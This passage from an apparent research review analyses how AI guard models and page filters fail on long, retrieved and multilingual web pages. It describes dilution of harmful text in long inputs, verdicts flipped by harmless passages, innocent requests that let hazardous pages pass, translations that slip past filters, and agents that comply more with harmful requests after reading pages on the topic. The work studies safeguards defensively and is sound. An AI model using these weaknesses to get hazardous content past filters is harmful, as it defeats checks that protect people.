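As such an input grows, the text gets longer and the harmful part becomes a smaller share of it. To separate these two effects, the team filled other inputs with copies of the harmful item instead of Wikipedia text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall fell from 85% to 68% with the harmful copies and from 76% to 25% with the harmless filler, so dilution accounts for most of the drop. In six of the guards, the attention on the harmful text (the weight it gets when the model computes its verdict)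 fell by a factor of three to five.

A page devoted to one hazardous procedure is more like the repeated copies, while a long forum thread with one hazardous post is more like the diluted version. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives some evidence on naturally long texts. Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens of harmful English prompts longer than 1,000 tokens. Each part separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The harm ran through the whole text, so tests with a single buried passage may be too pessimistic about many real pages.

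Long prompts were still harder to judge in Ronchetti's test of kNNGuard, which classifies a text by comparing a language model's internal activations on it with the activations on 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. The AUROC of this comparison fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on long ones, partly because all the examples were short. Adding a second set of long examples raised it to 0.72, and also scoring the text in windows of 256 tokens raised it to 0.83. Much of the loss thus came from comparing long prompts with short examples, which a developer can fix. In a low-resource language, though, even 50 long hazardous documents with reliable labels may be hard to find.

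To handle long inputs, ServiceNow, a software company, trained an 8-billion-parameter guard model on synthetic texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The model, described in *AprielGuard* (2025), also has an input format for passages and documents.

Chen and colleagues tried a simpler fix that needs no training. They split each input into segments of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each segment and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any segment. On inputs of 32,000 words, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 40 to between 76 and 78. On inputs of 256 words, it made the guards slightly worse.

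Splitting a page also raises the risk of a false alarm, because each segment can trigger one. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will block about 15% of harmless 2,000-word pages when it reads them in 16 segments. The main test hardly measured this problem, because the team had first removed every Wikipedia passage that any guard in a screening group flagged. Splitting also helped when the filler came from real chats, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia, which is somewhat reassuring.

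### How harmless passages change a verdict

She et al. tested how adding harmless retrieved passages to a request affects a guard model's judgment. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, a keyword search picked five passages from 27.9 million English Wikipedia passages. Five guard models then classified the query with and without the passages. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the other two were different sizes of gpt-oss, a general model prompted to act as a guard.

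A *flip* occurs when adding passages to a query changes the guard's classification. The flip rate is the share of items on which this happens. Measuring it doesn't require correct labels, so the team could also measure it for output guards, which classified answers written by eight language models.

| | Guards judging the query | Guards judging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 6,795 queries | 54,179 answers |
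| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 that the team checked by hand |

The first passage caused most of the flips. Going from one passage to ten added few more, but for some guards a larger share of the flips went from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4, that share rose from 55% to 95%. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, though usually somewhat fewer than relevant ones. A different search method lowered the flip rates but did not eliminate flips.

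With 1,569 harmless queries, the input guards changed their verdicts about 14% of the time. Most of these changes corrected a false alarm, and only a third were from right to wrong. Encyclopedic text seems to make guards more likely to judge any query safe, which reduces false alarms but also makes them miss more harmful queries.

She et al. tried two remedies. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer cut its flip rate by only 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

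These guards judged only the query or the answer, not the passage. The passages were harmless, and all the text was in English. The 10.9% is therefore not a miss rate for a page filter and can't be used to correct such a rate. The bias towards "safe" is more relevant, because a hazardous page may use the same factual, impersonal prose as an encyclopedia.

In She and colleagues' tests, one passage accounts for most of the loss in filter performance, while in *LongGuard* recall keeps falling as inputs get longer. Position probably explains part of the difference. She and colleagues put the query last, under its own heading. Chen and colleagues found that guards caught harmful prompts at either end of an input more often than in the middle, and the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at about 16,000. The hazardous part of a web page is not labelled and can be anywhere on the page, so a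 filter has to find it.

### The same guard on requests and on pages

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* provides the most useful evidence because Nawal and colleagues ran one guard on both harmful requests and real web pages. They built AgentREVEAL, a framework for testing how retrieved pages affect an agent's safety, and HarmURLBench, a set of 1,405 English web pages matched to 320 harmful behaviours. A GPT-4 model scored each page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the behaviour and for stance, where 1 means the page argues against the behaviour and 5 means it directly enables it. The team kept only pages with a relevance of at least 3 and aimed for one page at each stance for every behaviour. A human annotator rescored 300 pages without seeing the model's scores and agreed with them fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

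As a page filter, Llama Guard 3 (8B) flagged 39.4% of the pages that enable a behaviour and 18.8% of those that argue against it. Across all stances, it passed about three quarters of the pages. In a second test, the team used 577 pairs of a request and a page, taking only pages from the two extremes of stance. The table shows how often the guard flagged each kind of input:

| What the guard classified | Pages that argue against the act (281) | Pages that enable it (296) |
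|---|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| The page alone | 37.0% | 53.7% |
| The harmful request with the page | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| A harmless request with the page | 27.4% | 42.2% |

(The guard flagged more pages here than in the filter test, probably because the team presented the pages to it differently.)

The guard, subjects and language are the same in every row, but the guard flagged 97% of the requests and only about half of the pages that enable them. A developer who tested it only on prompts would badly overestimate how well it filters pages.

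The rate for enabling pages only approximates recall, because the stance score measures how much a page helps with a particular behaviour, and a page can help without being hazardous in itself. For example, a page with song lyrics directly enables a request to reproduce them. In the filter test, the guard applied its intellectual property label most often at every stance. The guard's recall on pages of hazardous technical detail could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

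Llama Guard 3 also flagged enabling pages only about one and a half to two times as often as pages that argue against the same behaviour. Lowering its threshold to catch more enabling pages would block many pages of warnings and safety advice too.

The guard did much better on ordinary pages. The team paired 488 trivia questions with pages that answer them, and the guard flagged 0.4% of those pages. That is far below the false positive rates in most prompt tests, where harmless items are often designed to resemble harmful ones. Prompt tests may therefore overstate false alarms in everyday browsing, so a developer may have some room to lower the threshold. But trivia pages are far from hazardous subjects, and a chemist or a nurse would notice many more blocked pages.

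The last two rows of the table show how much a guard relies on stated intent. As a possible defence, Nawal and colleagues gave the guard the request and the page together. With harmful requests, it flagged 86% of all pairs, compared with 97% when it saw the request alone. When the team replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the page, the rate dropped to 35%. The guard had flagged 46% when it saw the page alone, so adding an innocent request made it more likely to pass the same page.

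A page filter is most useful when nothing in the request suggests that the page is hazardous. To use both signals, a developer should probably have the guard classify the page twice, once alone and once with the request, and block it if either verdict is "unsafe".

### Pages that argue against the harm

The main experiment in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* had no filter. It measured how harmful an agent's answers were after reading pages of each stance, on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages for eight open-weight models:

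| What the agent read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| Stance 1 (argues against the behaviour) | 2.25 |
| Stance 2 | 2.73 |
| Stance 3 (neutral) | 2.71 |
| Stance 4 | 2.71 |
| Stance 5 (directly enables the behaviour) | 2.91 |

Harm rose even with pages that discourage the act, such as warnings and safety notices. It rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. Harm also rose in five closed-weight models and DeepSeek-V3, but the change was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude model.

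Nawal and colleagues hold that a page on the subject triggers what the model already knows. The low score for unrelated pages supports this view, as does a test on two Qwen models. Masking the subject's key terms in pages that argued against the act restored roughly three quarters of the models' lost tendency to refuse, although the pages still made that argument.

This puts a limit on what a filter for hazardous text can do. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every stance 5 page. If the agent then reads nothing, the average harm score falls from 2.91 to 1.80. If it reads another page on the same subject, the score falls only to between 2.25 and 2.73. The filter would have to block pages by subject to do better, and it would then remove the medical, safety and news pages that make an agent useful. Knowledge removal would ease this problem, because a warning page would then have little to bring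 out. (The stance levels necessarily use different pages, which may also differ in length or authority, so the steps between them are approximate.)

Nawal and colleagues also tested two common ways of shortening pages for an agent. In six models, full pages raised the harm score by 0.92 points compared with no page. The rise was 0.58 points when GPT-4o replaced each page with a 400-word summary, and 0.88 points when the agent got only the five passages most relevant to the request. Shortening a page therefore does little by itself to protect the model.

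Giving the agent only selected passages or a summary could make a filter's job easier. If the agent will read only five passages, the filter can check those five instead of the whole page, which reduces dilution and the chances of a false alarm. If the page is in another language, a model could summarize it in English, and both the filter and the agent would read only the summary. Any hazardous detail left out of the summary would then never reach the agent, whereas a filter that translates first can approve a softened translation and let the original through. However, the agent also loses harmless detail, and the model that writes the summary has to read the page unfiltered.

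### Technical terms and mixed languages

Technical vocabulary could help a filter, because names of substances and organisms are rare in ordinary text and many keep nearly the same form across languages. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* relied on such terms. But they identify a page's subject better than its purpose, and a safety manual uses many of the same terms as a hazardous page. A small guard model may also fail to recognize specialist terms in a language it was trained on only a little.

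*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for text and images, treats judging requests and judging replies as separate problems. Guards often miss harmful requests that are not in English, and judging replies also requires them to recognize technical jargon. The evaluation does not isolate the effect of jargon, but it shows how much scores depend on the kind of text. In its loose setting, Qwen3Guard (8B) had an F1 of 0.84 on translated safety prompts and 0.52 on toxic prompts collected in many languages. This 32-point gap is larger than most gaps between English and other languages in earlier tests.

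*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists dialects and code-mixing (switching languages within a text) among the things that make toxicity harder to detect. Unusual spellings and mixed scripts can break words into fragments that a model handles badly. Most of this research concerns insults and other toxic language, often in informal writing. Technical pages tend to use standard spelling, so these problems may affect them less.

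Surrounding a harmful passage with foreign-language text seems less of a problem. When Chen and colleagues used Chinese Wikipedia as filler, the recall of six guards fell from 72% at 256 words to 39% at 32,000. With English filler, it fell from 79% to 29%. The comparison is rough because the Chinese test used a smaller sample, but recall did not fall further with Chinese filler than with English. The harmful items stayed in their original language, so the test does not show how well guards detect a hazardous passage in a low-resource language inside an English page.

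A page's language may also affect how much of it a filter reads, because models split text in some languages, such as Amharic, into more pieces, called tokens, than English text of the same length. A filter that cuts off text beyond its token limit will read less of an Amharic page than of an equally long English one. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for attacks on language models, accepts only 512 tokens, so *AprielGuard*'s developers had to feed it long texts in overlapping pieces.

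### Classifiers that clean training data

Developers already run multilingual classifiers on whole documents when they prepare training data, and these classifiers are the closest thing to a multilingual page filter. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual language model, the developers filtered web documents in nine languages for toxicity. They used XLM-R, the model underlying CREST, to turn each document into a vector, and trained a small classifier on the vectors for each language. They removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

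Removing a fixed share means that scores don't have to be comparable between Polish and English. A page filter could do something similar by setting a separate threshold for each language, so that it flags the same small share of ordinary pages in each. This would equalize false alarm rates but not recall, because a classifier that works poorly in a language will flag the wrong pages. Losing 5% of the pages it fetches would also harm an agent more than losing 5% of its documents would harm a training set.

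*Common Corpus* (2025), a large open collection of training text, includes Celadon, a toxicity classifier for nine languages. Celadon performs about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that produced most of its training labels, and it scores 100,000 text segments in five minutes, compared with Llama's 3.4 hours. At that speed, checking every page an agent fetches would take very little time. But Celadon's developers built it for old books and newspapers with scanning errors, and they warn that it may not work on web text without adaptation.

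Other classifiers select documents for quality. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically measured how well a quality classifier generalizes across language families. Quality is also a poor stand-in for safety, because a clear and accurate page of hazardous instructions would score well. Toxicity is not a much better stand-in, since such a page can be polite. *Deep Ignorance* filtered for hazardous technical content, but its classifier worked on English training data.

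### What carries over from prompts

Guards that do worse outside English on short prompts probably do worse outside English on retrieved pages too. If the cause is that they have seen less text and fewer safety examples in other languages, it should also affect how they read pages. The gap is not limited to prompts, since guards tested on SEA-SafeguardBench lost as much performance outside English on general responses as on general prompts. Very long pages may be an exception, because some guards catch almost nothing on them in any language.

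The size of the gap between languages on short prompts does not carry over to retrieved pages. Suppose a filter has recall of 0.95 on English prompts and 0.70 on prompts in another language, and that moving to pages halves both, to 0.475 and 0.35. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, and the filter misses about 1.2 times as many hazardous pages in the other language as in English, instead of six times as many. If long technical text is especially hard for the filter in the other language, recall there might instead be 0.10, and the gap would grow to 37.5 points. The evidence does not favour either case.

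A guard's ranking on short text does not reliably predict its ranking on long text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, WildGuard, an English guard, caught 86% of harmful items in 256-word inputs, and Llama Guard 3 caught 66%. At 4,000 words, WildGuard caught 14% and Llama Guard 3 caught 26%.

The weakest assumption is that filters have high recall in English. Llama Guard 3 passed around half of the English pages that enable harmful behaviour, yet much of the concern about other languages assumes that filters work in English. With a guard like this, language is a smaller part of the problem than prompt tests suggest. Language could matter more as developers fix the problems with length and tone, because they will probably fix them in English first.

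A fairly cheap experiment could measure the gap on pages directly. The pages from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* would suit it because they have the same content in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. Running several guards on these pages and on ordinary pages in each language would give each guard's recall and false positive rate in all five languages.

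## Whether agents find and understand pages in these languages

A filter that works poorly in a language can lead to harm only if hazardous pages exist in that language, the agent's searches find them, and the model understands them. If any of these is unlikely, a weak filter matters less than its miss rate suggests.

Nearly all the evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as identifying an obscure film or finding a figure in a company report. It shows what agents can do, but an agent given a harmful request might refuse before using any of these skills.

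### Searching in the language

An agent that searched only in English would rarely meet a page in another language. In *COCOONBENCH*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents search in languages other than the one they start in. They built 200 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each question gives two or more clues to one answer, and the clues depend on people or places that Wikidata names only in certain languages, never in English or Chinese. In one example, a church has a usable name only in French, a person has one only in Serbian, and both clues point to the same town. The team dropped any question whose answer turned up in test searches in a single language.

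Each question came in three versions: English, Chinese and a language connected with one of the clues. Ten recent models answered them with Google and a tool for opening pages. Average accuracy ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The team then traced the wrong answers back to the point where the search broke down:

| What happened in the search | Share of classifiable errors |
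|---|---|
| The agent stayed in the question's language or in English | 5.8% |
| It moved to languages that were no use for the question | 22.2% |
| It reached some of the languages it needed but not all | 37.8% |
| It reached all of them but did not gather the evidence | 32.3% |
| It came across strong evidence and still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

So these agents readily search in other languages, and their usual mistake is to pick the wrong ones or stop too soon. This weakens any reassurance that rests on agents reading only English.

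The 5.8% is a share of errors, not of searches, and the same figure for Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate model, was 15.5%. More importantly, the questions were designed so that English searches would fail. An agent with an ordinary question usually finds plenty of English pages on its first attempt and has no reason to look further. The test therefore shows that agents can change languages when they must, but not how often they do so in everyday use. It also provides little evidence about the languages with the least text, since most of the 33 languages used for the third version are European and none is from sub-Saharan Africa.

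Zeng and colleagues compared the same model on the same question in English and in the clue's language. When the question was in the clue's language, agents reached all the languages they needed 15 percentage points more often, but they also went into useless languages 13 percentage points more often. Accuracy hardly changed. A non-English request therefore seems to draw the agent towards non-English pages, which gives the page filter more of them to judge. The request's language also affects whether the model fetches a page at all.

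*MARCA* (2026), a benchmark that compares web searches in English and Portuguese, found that switching to Portuguese helped some models and hurt others. It suggests that some models quietly translate Portuguese questions into English before searching, which works when English pages have the answer but fails on topics that only Brazilian sites cover. An agent that does this would also meet fewer pages that an English-trained filter handles badly.

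### How often agents find what they look for

*HYPERBROWSECOMP* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) has 423 very hard questions in 13 languages, written by native or highly proficient speakers. The best of five models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 31.7% of them. This low score is easy to misread, because the questions are hard for people too. On a sample of 30 questions in three Southeast Asian languages, the model got 13 right, and native speakers who could browse but not use AI got 15. The benchmark is hard partly because about 64% of its questions need evidence from something other than plain text, such as a video or a chart.

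The benchmark's scores were not consistently higher in languages with more text on the web. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 60% of the Vietnamese questions, 42% of the Uzbek ones and 13% of the German ones. But each language has its own questions, so the German set may be harder. How well an agent works in a language also depends on its search tool. Replacing the developer's own search with an outside service raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 19% to 27% and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 32% to 22%.

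Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used *GTA*, a system that generates multi-step tasks from live websites, to test an agent called Browser Use on sites in several languages. The agent completed none of the tasks on a German and an Italian site and 2.9% on a Japanese one, compared with 6.0% and 8.2% on two English-language health sites. These results are weak evidence of an English bias because the scores are so close to zero, the tasks differed from site to site, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. GPT-4o could read German and Italian well, so the failures probably came from navigating the sites. In a sample of 100 failures across the whole benchmark, 90 involved not reaching all the pages the task required.

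Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, because they changed only the language of the evidence. They started with 830 difficult English questions and a fixed collection of documents, then used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting documents into 11 languages. The questions and expected answers stayed in English. In the setting described here, all the supporting documents for a question are in one language.

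Accuracy dropped sharply when the documents were translated. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly with the original documents and 42.3% with the translated ones. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 38.1% to 15.2%. Both agents used a multilingual search tool that compares texts by meaning. With a tool that matches words, the share of supporting documents that DeepSeek-V4-Pro found fell from 51% to 19%. This drop is expected, because the translated pages contain hardly any English words for an English query to match.

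The team also gave three of the agents all the supporting documents directly, to test reading separately from finding. Each cell in the table gives three averages: one for questions whose documents stayed in English, one for seven widely used languages (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish) and one for four African languages (Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu).

| Agent | Supporting documents found by searching | Correct answers when given the documents |
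|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% / 25% / 15% | 91% / 80% / 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% / 31% / 21% | 93% / 86% / 82% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49% / 28% / 18% | 93% / 90% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75% / 57% / 43% | Not tested |

Working in less widely used languages hurts an agent's search far more than its reading. Qwen3.6-35B found 28% of the documents in the widely used languages and 18% in the African ones, but it answered 90% and 87% of the questions once it had the documents. Lu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of text in a language mainly hurts the search for evidence, before the model reads it. The language groups contain different questions, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the search and answer scores is much too large for that to explain.

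Even without a page filter, poor search keeps many pages away from the agent. This protection is weak, however, because agents find more pages when they search more or use better models. GPT-OSS-20B found 9% of the translated documents when it made about two searches per question and 33% when it made about 29. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a larger share of the documents in African languages than GPT-OSS-120B found of those in widely used languages.

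The experiment also differs from the real web in ways that could make agents either more or less likely to use pages in these languages. Every question had supporting documents in the chosen language and no equivalent in English, so the agents could not rely on English pages instead. But the supporting documents competed in search with many English documents on related subjects. In about two thirds of the cases where GPT-OSS-120B cited nothing useful, it had found none of the supporting documents and had cited English ones that only looked relevant.

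Many systems have another step that can exclude pages in other languages. After a search, a *reranker* (a model that sorts results by relevance) picks the few documents that the main model will read. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers systematically favour documents in English and in the language of the query. With one widely used reranker, documents in these languages made up around 60% of those selected. A hazardous page in a third language may therefore be excluded before the main model reads it, though an agent that opens pages directly may not use a reranker.

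Developers are now working to remove these obstacles because the obstacles also keep agents from useful pages. *MARS* (2026) describes training agents to search versions of Wikipedia in several languages. The agent is told that the best evidence may be in a different language from the question, and that it should translate or transliterate names to suit the version it is searching. It also receives hints about how names appear in the documents, which it can reuse in later searches. An agent that learns this well will find more Swahili pages on all subjects, including the few that a filter should have blocked.

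### Whether the pages exist

One argument for worrying less about low-resource languages is that the shortage of text that weakens safety filters also limits the hazardous material an agent can find. On this view, the languages that filters read poorly have little technical writing.

The amount of text in each language supports this. If hazardous technical pages made up the same share of the text in every language, then going by the mC4 corpus, there would be about 430 in Chinese and one in Igbo for every 30,000 in English. The real imbalance is probably larger, because specialists in smaller language communities often publish in English or another international language.

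Scientific publishing follows a similar pattern. In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents on biodiversity conservation published in 2014. Of the 75,513 they found, 35.6% were not in English, and most of these were in Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese or French. The figures are old and cover one subject, and conservation work often serves local readers, so other sciences may use more English. Still, multilingual guards commonly cover the languages of these large non-English literatures. PolyGuard and BabelGuard, for example, both cover Chinese.

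The scarcity argument is sound for the languages with the least text. It is weaker elsewhere, because a guard trained only on English safety data can easily perform poorly in a language with an enormous technical literature. OpenAI's moderation service performed worse outside English in tests that included some of the most widely written languages in the world.

The number of pages in a language is also an imperfect guide to whether an agent will find something. A search engine looks for the best match, so one relevant page may be enough, and doubling the number of pages does not double the chance of finding one. Zeng and colleagues could build their questions only because some people and places have names in a few smaller languages but none in English, which shows that small languages hold information that is hard to reach from outside. But most of it is local, such as the history of a parish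 church, while important technical findings tend to reach English eventually.

Pages in these languages may also be machine translations of text written in another language. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) searched the web for sentences that appear in several languages and collected 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages. Of these, 57.1% belonged to sets of translations covering at least three languages. The quality of these translations was low and fell as the number of languages rose, which suggests that machines produced them. Such text makes up a large share of all web text in lower-resource languages.

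A count of pages in a small language may therefore overstate how much original writing it has, which strengthens the scarcity argument. But translation can also bring English material into languages where filters are weak, which undermines it. Thompson and colleagues found that text translated into many languages was mostly short, simple and of poor quality, consistent with sites producing content cheaply to earn advertising money. Long technical documents are not typical of that material, and a poor translation may garble the names and quantities that make such a document hazardous. Both limits depend on the cost and quality of translation, so they could weaken, as translators have improved a great deal since 2024.

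A page that only translates an English original matters only if the original does not reach the agent. If the filter blocks the original, the translation gives the same information another chance to get through, in a language the filter may read less well.

### Understanding the page

When an agent fetches a Hindi page for an English-speaking user, the model normally processes the Hindi text together with the question and answers in English, without first writing out a translation. Researchers sometimes say loosely that the model "translates internally". They are referring to the shared representations behind cross-lingual transfer, where text in different languages produces similar patterns of activation inside the model.

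A model that translates a page internally leaves no written translation for a developer to check with an English guard, so translate-first filtering needs a separate translator.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?*, in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the Llama 2 models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last is meant to predict the next word. The team decoded the activations from earlier layers as if they came from the last one. They used prompts with one obvious next word in a language other than English, such as Chinese. In the middle layers, the English version of that word often became the most likely, and the non-English word overtook it only near the final layer.

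Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers hold concepts that belong to no particular language but are closer to English words than to words in other languages, because English dominated the training data. They considered this a more careful interpretation than saying the model thinks in English. Llama 2 is several generations old, and the bias towards English may be weaker in models trained on a broader mix of languages.

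Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later traced this sharing in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable. Much the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and separate, language-specific features determined the language of the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did. If that trend holds, comprehension in other languages should improve as models grow, even without much more text in those languages.

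Shared features show how understanding can carry over between languages, but the right-hand column of the table from Lu and colleagues is more useful for judging how much of a real page a model understands. GPT-OSS-20B scored about 21 points lower on documents in the four African languages than on English ones, GPT-OSS-120B 11 points lower and Qwen3.6-35B 6 points lower. These open models are well below the current frontier, where the loss is presumably smaller still. This fits fairly well with the comprehension probe in the October 2026 language study, in which closed models understood most requests in lower-resource languages.

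The amount of text in a language does not explain all the variation. All three models did worse with Japanese documents than with Swahili ones, even though the web has far more Japanese. Each language had only about 70 questions, but the result is consistent enough across models to be evidence against ranking languages simply by their share of the web.

Reading a page to answer these questions is also easier than following technical instructions. The answer is usually a name, a date or a number, and a model can find it even if it misunderstands much of the rest of the page. To follow a procedure, a model must get nearly every step right. If it understood each of ten steps 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The 87% for African languages is therefore probably an upper limit on how well Qwen3.6-35B would use a long technical page.

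The documents are translations too. Bilingual experts rated their accuracy between 4.1 and 4.9 out of 5, with the three lowest scores in African languages, so bad translation may have caused some of the loss. But text translated from English may also be easier for these models than text by native writers.

The language of the instructions affects accuracy as well. When Lu and colleagues also translated the question and the agent's instructions into the language of the documents, accuracy fell by a further 5.9 points in GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4 in GPT-OSS-120B. A user who writes in a low-resource language may therefore get a model that refuses less reliably, as Nawal and colleagues found, but is also slightly worse at using what it reads.

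A model may understand a page without relying on it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models long texts in which statements in different languages contradicted each other. The models mostly ignored the contradiction and gave a single answer. GPT-5 mini picked the English statement 221 times and the Russian one 38 times. Several models favoured the language of the prompt, although one other model showed almost no preference between languages. An English page that contradicts a hazardous one could therefore reduce its effect, but not if the hazardous page is the only one with the relevant detail.

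### Combining the conditions

These conditions can be combined with the filter's miss rate. For one request and one language, let

- *s* be the chance that the agent searches in that language
- *e* be the chance that a relevant hazardous page exists there and the search returns it, given that the agent searches in the language
- *r* be the filter's recall on such pages
- *c* be the chance that the model understands the page well enough to use it, given that the filter missed it

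The chance that a hazardous page reaches the model and is of use to it is then

*P* = *s* × *e* × (1 − *r*) × *c*

This calculation extends the earlier one, which multiplied miss rate by comprehension and assumed that the agent had found the page. All the numbers below are invented, and the languages other than English represent types of language, not specific real ones.

| Language | *s* | *e* | 1 − *r* | *c* | *P* |
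|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.4% |
| A: large technical literature | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.7% |
| B: moderate amount of text | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| C: very little text | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.02% |

The filter misses 14 times as many hazardous pages in language C as in English, but the overall chance is more than 100 times lower. Because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, an *e* of 0.01 keeps the overall chance at or below 1%, whatever the other factors are. Even a perfect filter for language C would lower the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. Reducing the miss rate in language A from 15% to 10% would lower it by about 0.6 percentage points, over 30 times as much, although a developer who looked only at miss rates would work on language C first.

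Smaller factors can increase by a larger proportion. In language B, perfect comprehension would raise *P* by only a ninth, since *c* is already 0.90. If agents searched in the language three times as often, *P* would triple to 1.6%, and the developer would have to cut the miss rate from 30% to 10% to offset the increase.

The formula needs conditional probabilities, but the published figures are averages. Suppose that half the hazardous pages in a language are clearly written and half are garbled. The filter misses 10% of the clear pages and 50% of the garbled ones, and the model understands all of the clear pages and 40% of the garbled ones. The average miss rate is 30% and average comprehension is 70%, which multiply to 21%. But because most of the pages that pass the filter are garbled, only 15% of hazardous pages both pass and are understood by the model. Multiplying averages overstates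 the risk if the filter and the model tend to fail on the same pages. It understates the risk when the filter mostly misses fluent pages with unfamiliar vocabulary that a larger model reads easily.

Looking at one language at a time can also understate the risk, because an agent can try several. With 20 languages like B, each with a 0.5% chance of yielding a usable page, the chance that at least one does is about 10% if the languages are independent. They are not fully independent, since a subject with no pages in one small language probably has none in another, so the true figure would be lower. An agent that searches widely could still face a noticeable risk.

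Other languages add less risk when the filter also misses many English pages. If a filter lets through half of the hazardous English pages, which is close to what Llama Guard 3 did in the tests by Nawal and colleagues, a page in another language often adds nothing to what the agent has already read. The extra risk is largest when the filter works well in English and the information remains available in another language in a form that the model can use.

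Of the four factors, *s* is the most likely to rise, because developers want agents that find the best evidence in any language and are beginning to train for it. The share of existing pages that a search returns, which is part of *e*, should rise for the same reason. The number of pages is harder to predict, because machine translation adds text quickly but has so far mostly added text of little technical value. Comprehension is already high in the stronger models, so it has little room to improve except in the languages with the least text. The miss rate is the only factor that the filter's developer controls directly, and multilingual training can lower it. It may not fall fast enough to offset better search, because better search benefits every user and developers have commercial reasons to improve search first.
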